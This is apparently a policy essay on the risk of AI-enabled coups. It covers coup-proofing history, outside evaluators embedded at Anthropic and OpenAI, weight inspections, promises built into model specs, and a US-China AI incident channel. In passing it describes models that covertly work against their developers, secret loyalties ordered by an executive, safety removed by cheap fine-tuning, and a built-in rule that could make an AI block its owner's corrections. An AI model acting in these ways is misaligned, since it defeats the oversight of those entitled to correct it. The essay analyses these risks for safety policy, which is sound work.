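A ruler can justify promoting his friends as protection against coups. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan described how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria relied on relatives and members of trusted communities, built armed forces parallel to the regular army, and set security agencies to watch everyone, including one another. These measures protected the ruler without protecting the country from him.

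It doesn't always protect the ruler well, either. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) found that forces outside the regular army make coups more likely to fail but don't generally discourage attempts. It also found that creating a new force makes an attempt more likely, perhaps because regular officers resent it.

A president could do much the same with AI by appointing loyal auditors and dismissing engineers as unreliable, and anyone who objected would look like a plotter. Dividing authority among five people doesn't help if one person chooses them all. Forethought's best answer is to share information and AI strategy tools with people who have different interests, including legislators from every major party, company employees and independent bodies. A safeguard is less open to this abuse if the ruler's opponents help appoint the people who run it.

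That answer depends on opponents who can operate openly. Forethought says its analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies, although many of the principles apply more widely. In China, the other leading AI country, the Communist Party appoints the generals, judges and regulators. Separate teams and code review might stop a Chinese engineer or a disloyal general, but they would be much less likely to restrain the party's leader.

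### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have started, but Anthropic has gone considerably further.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other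 evaluators so far have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its first phase, which involves METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) says Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and can speak only to employees OpenAI selects. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable.

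Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. He thinks it may well satisfy a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to use outside evaluators. His criticism seems fair, since most people would not say that a four-month project with agreed questions gives evaluators an employee's access.

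These evaluators look mainly for AI that misbehaves, and only incidentally for people who misuse it. Apollo's task is to find out whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", according to OpenAI's description quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a chief executive had ordered the secret loyalty himself, a model that served him would be doing what its most senior developer intended. Apollo might still come across the evidence, because it will examine some training data and records of changes to training, but nobody has asked it to investigate OpenAI's leaders.

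An employee who suspected such an order would also have trouble making that public through Apollo. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be much more useful for detecting a seizure.

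### Letting inspectors see without helping thieves

Foreign governments would like a similar view of a rival's AI, and Delaney's suggestion of forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity, level 5 on a scale RAND published in 2024, would give them one. A company at level 5 could probably hold off most top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers, while level 3 should be enough to stop criminal gangs and insiders. A company could therefore stop short of level 5 and still guard its weights against a dishonest engineer. But the most capable state hackers include those of the country that owns the AI. If some of them joined a military faction, they would find the same openings the company had left for foreigners.

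Inspection could show who controls an AI without those openings, because inspectors would not need to be able to copy it. They could check the fingerprints of important models, watch the entrances through sealed cameras, confirm that two people must approve any change to the weights, and interview the staff who hold the keys. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment during some inspections. METR's arrangement at Anthropic also suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal without seeing a model's architecture.

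Someone who had altered the model could still fool an inspector as easily as an auditor by presenting an untouched copy, and lawful updates would change the fingerprint every few weeks. Governments can also use inspections to spy. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government, as Iraqi officials had alleged.

Inspection also doesn't let a rival disable the AI, an ability that supporters of MAIM want in addition to monitoring. But when the concern is a seizure, a rival that can see the lawful controller is still in control has less need to sabotage the AI, and the owner can fix its security without alarming anyone. Inspection therefore seems the better choice if governments can agree to it, though they have made little progress towards anything so intrusive.

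### Promises built into an AI

A government could also try to build its promises into the AI. Delaney mentions that the United States might add a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments to its model specs, the documents describing how an AI should behave. The AI would also have to block attempts to create a new AI without that rule. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to constrain itself that much.

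Such a rule might delay a general who had the passwords but no engineers, which could give the lawful government time to cut off the electricity. It would be much weaker against a captor who could retrain the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by training it on only ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. That model is now very old, and researchers have since designed safeguards meant to survive retraining, but in 2024 Qi and others showed that small changes to the attack could defeat two of them. Training a consistent aim out of a frontier model might be harder than training out a refusal, but a foreign government would be unwise to rely on that difficulty for its survival.

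If the AI had to block any successor without the rule, it might stop its lawful owner from correcting a mistake as well as a captor from retraining it. It would have to judge who was entitled to give orders, perhaps during a coup in which both sides claimed to be the government. The rule could also be ambiguous abroad. If officers had just overthrown a neighbouring president, the AI might refuse to help restore him because it now counted the officers as the government.

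Foreigners would also need proof that the promise was in the model and had no secret exception, which raises the problems of auditing again. Built-in promises are probably most useful for delaying a captor when there are people who can use the delay.

### Would one government warn another?

Governments could reduce the danger of a mistaken attack by agreeing to tell each other when they lost control of an AI. The United States and the Soviet Union made a limited agreement of this kind in 1971. Each promised to guard its nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk nuclear war. The duty to notify did not clearly cover a captured warhead that nobody could yet set off.

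A new arrangement between the United States and China might one day serve this purpose. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what information the two governments would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

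No published term covers a seizure. The closest the two sides came was in talks before the summit, when they discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). A faction that used a captured AI to attack a foreign country might count as a non-state group, but one that had only seized the data centre would not have attacked anyone abroad.

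The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for* did not raise the possibility either. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warned the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks, neither of which covers a coup at an AI project.

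On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a week later that public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

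Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and not to let AI take major military action by itself. This could help to prevent coups if it keeps many officers in the chain of command, but one general giving orders to ten thousand robots would also count as human involvement.

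At a friendly meeting in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Anyone designing the channel should plan for when one of them is no longer in charge.

A government that had lost control of its AI would be more willing to tell a rival if the two had agreed beforehand on how the rival would respond, such as by holding its forces back for a set number of hours and blocking the captor's cloud accounts. The captor might have taken over the office that sends these messages, and would use it to say that all was well. Separate lines to the legislature, the military command and the AI company would make this deception harder, because he would have to capture all of them or explain why some had stopped responding. But if the captor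 were the head of state, he could order most of these bodies to give the same answer.
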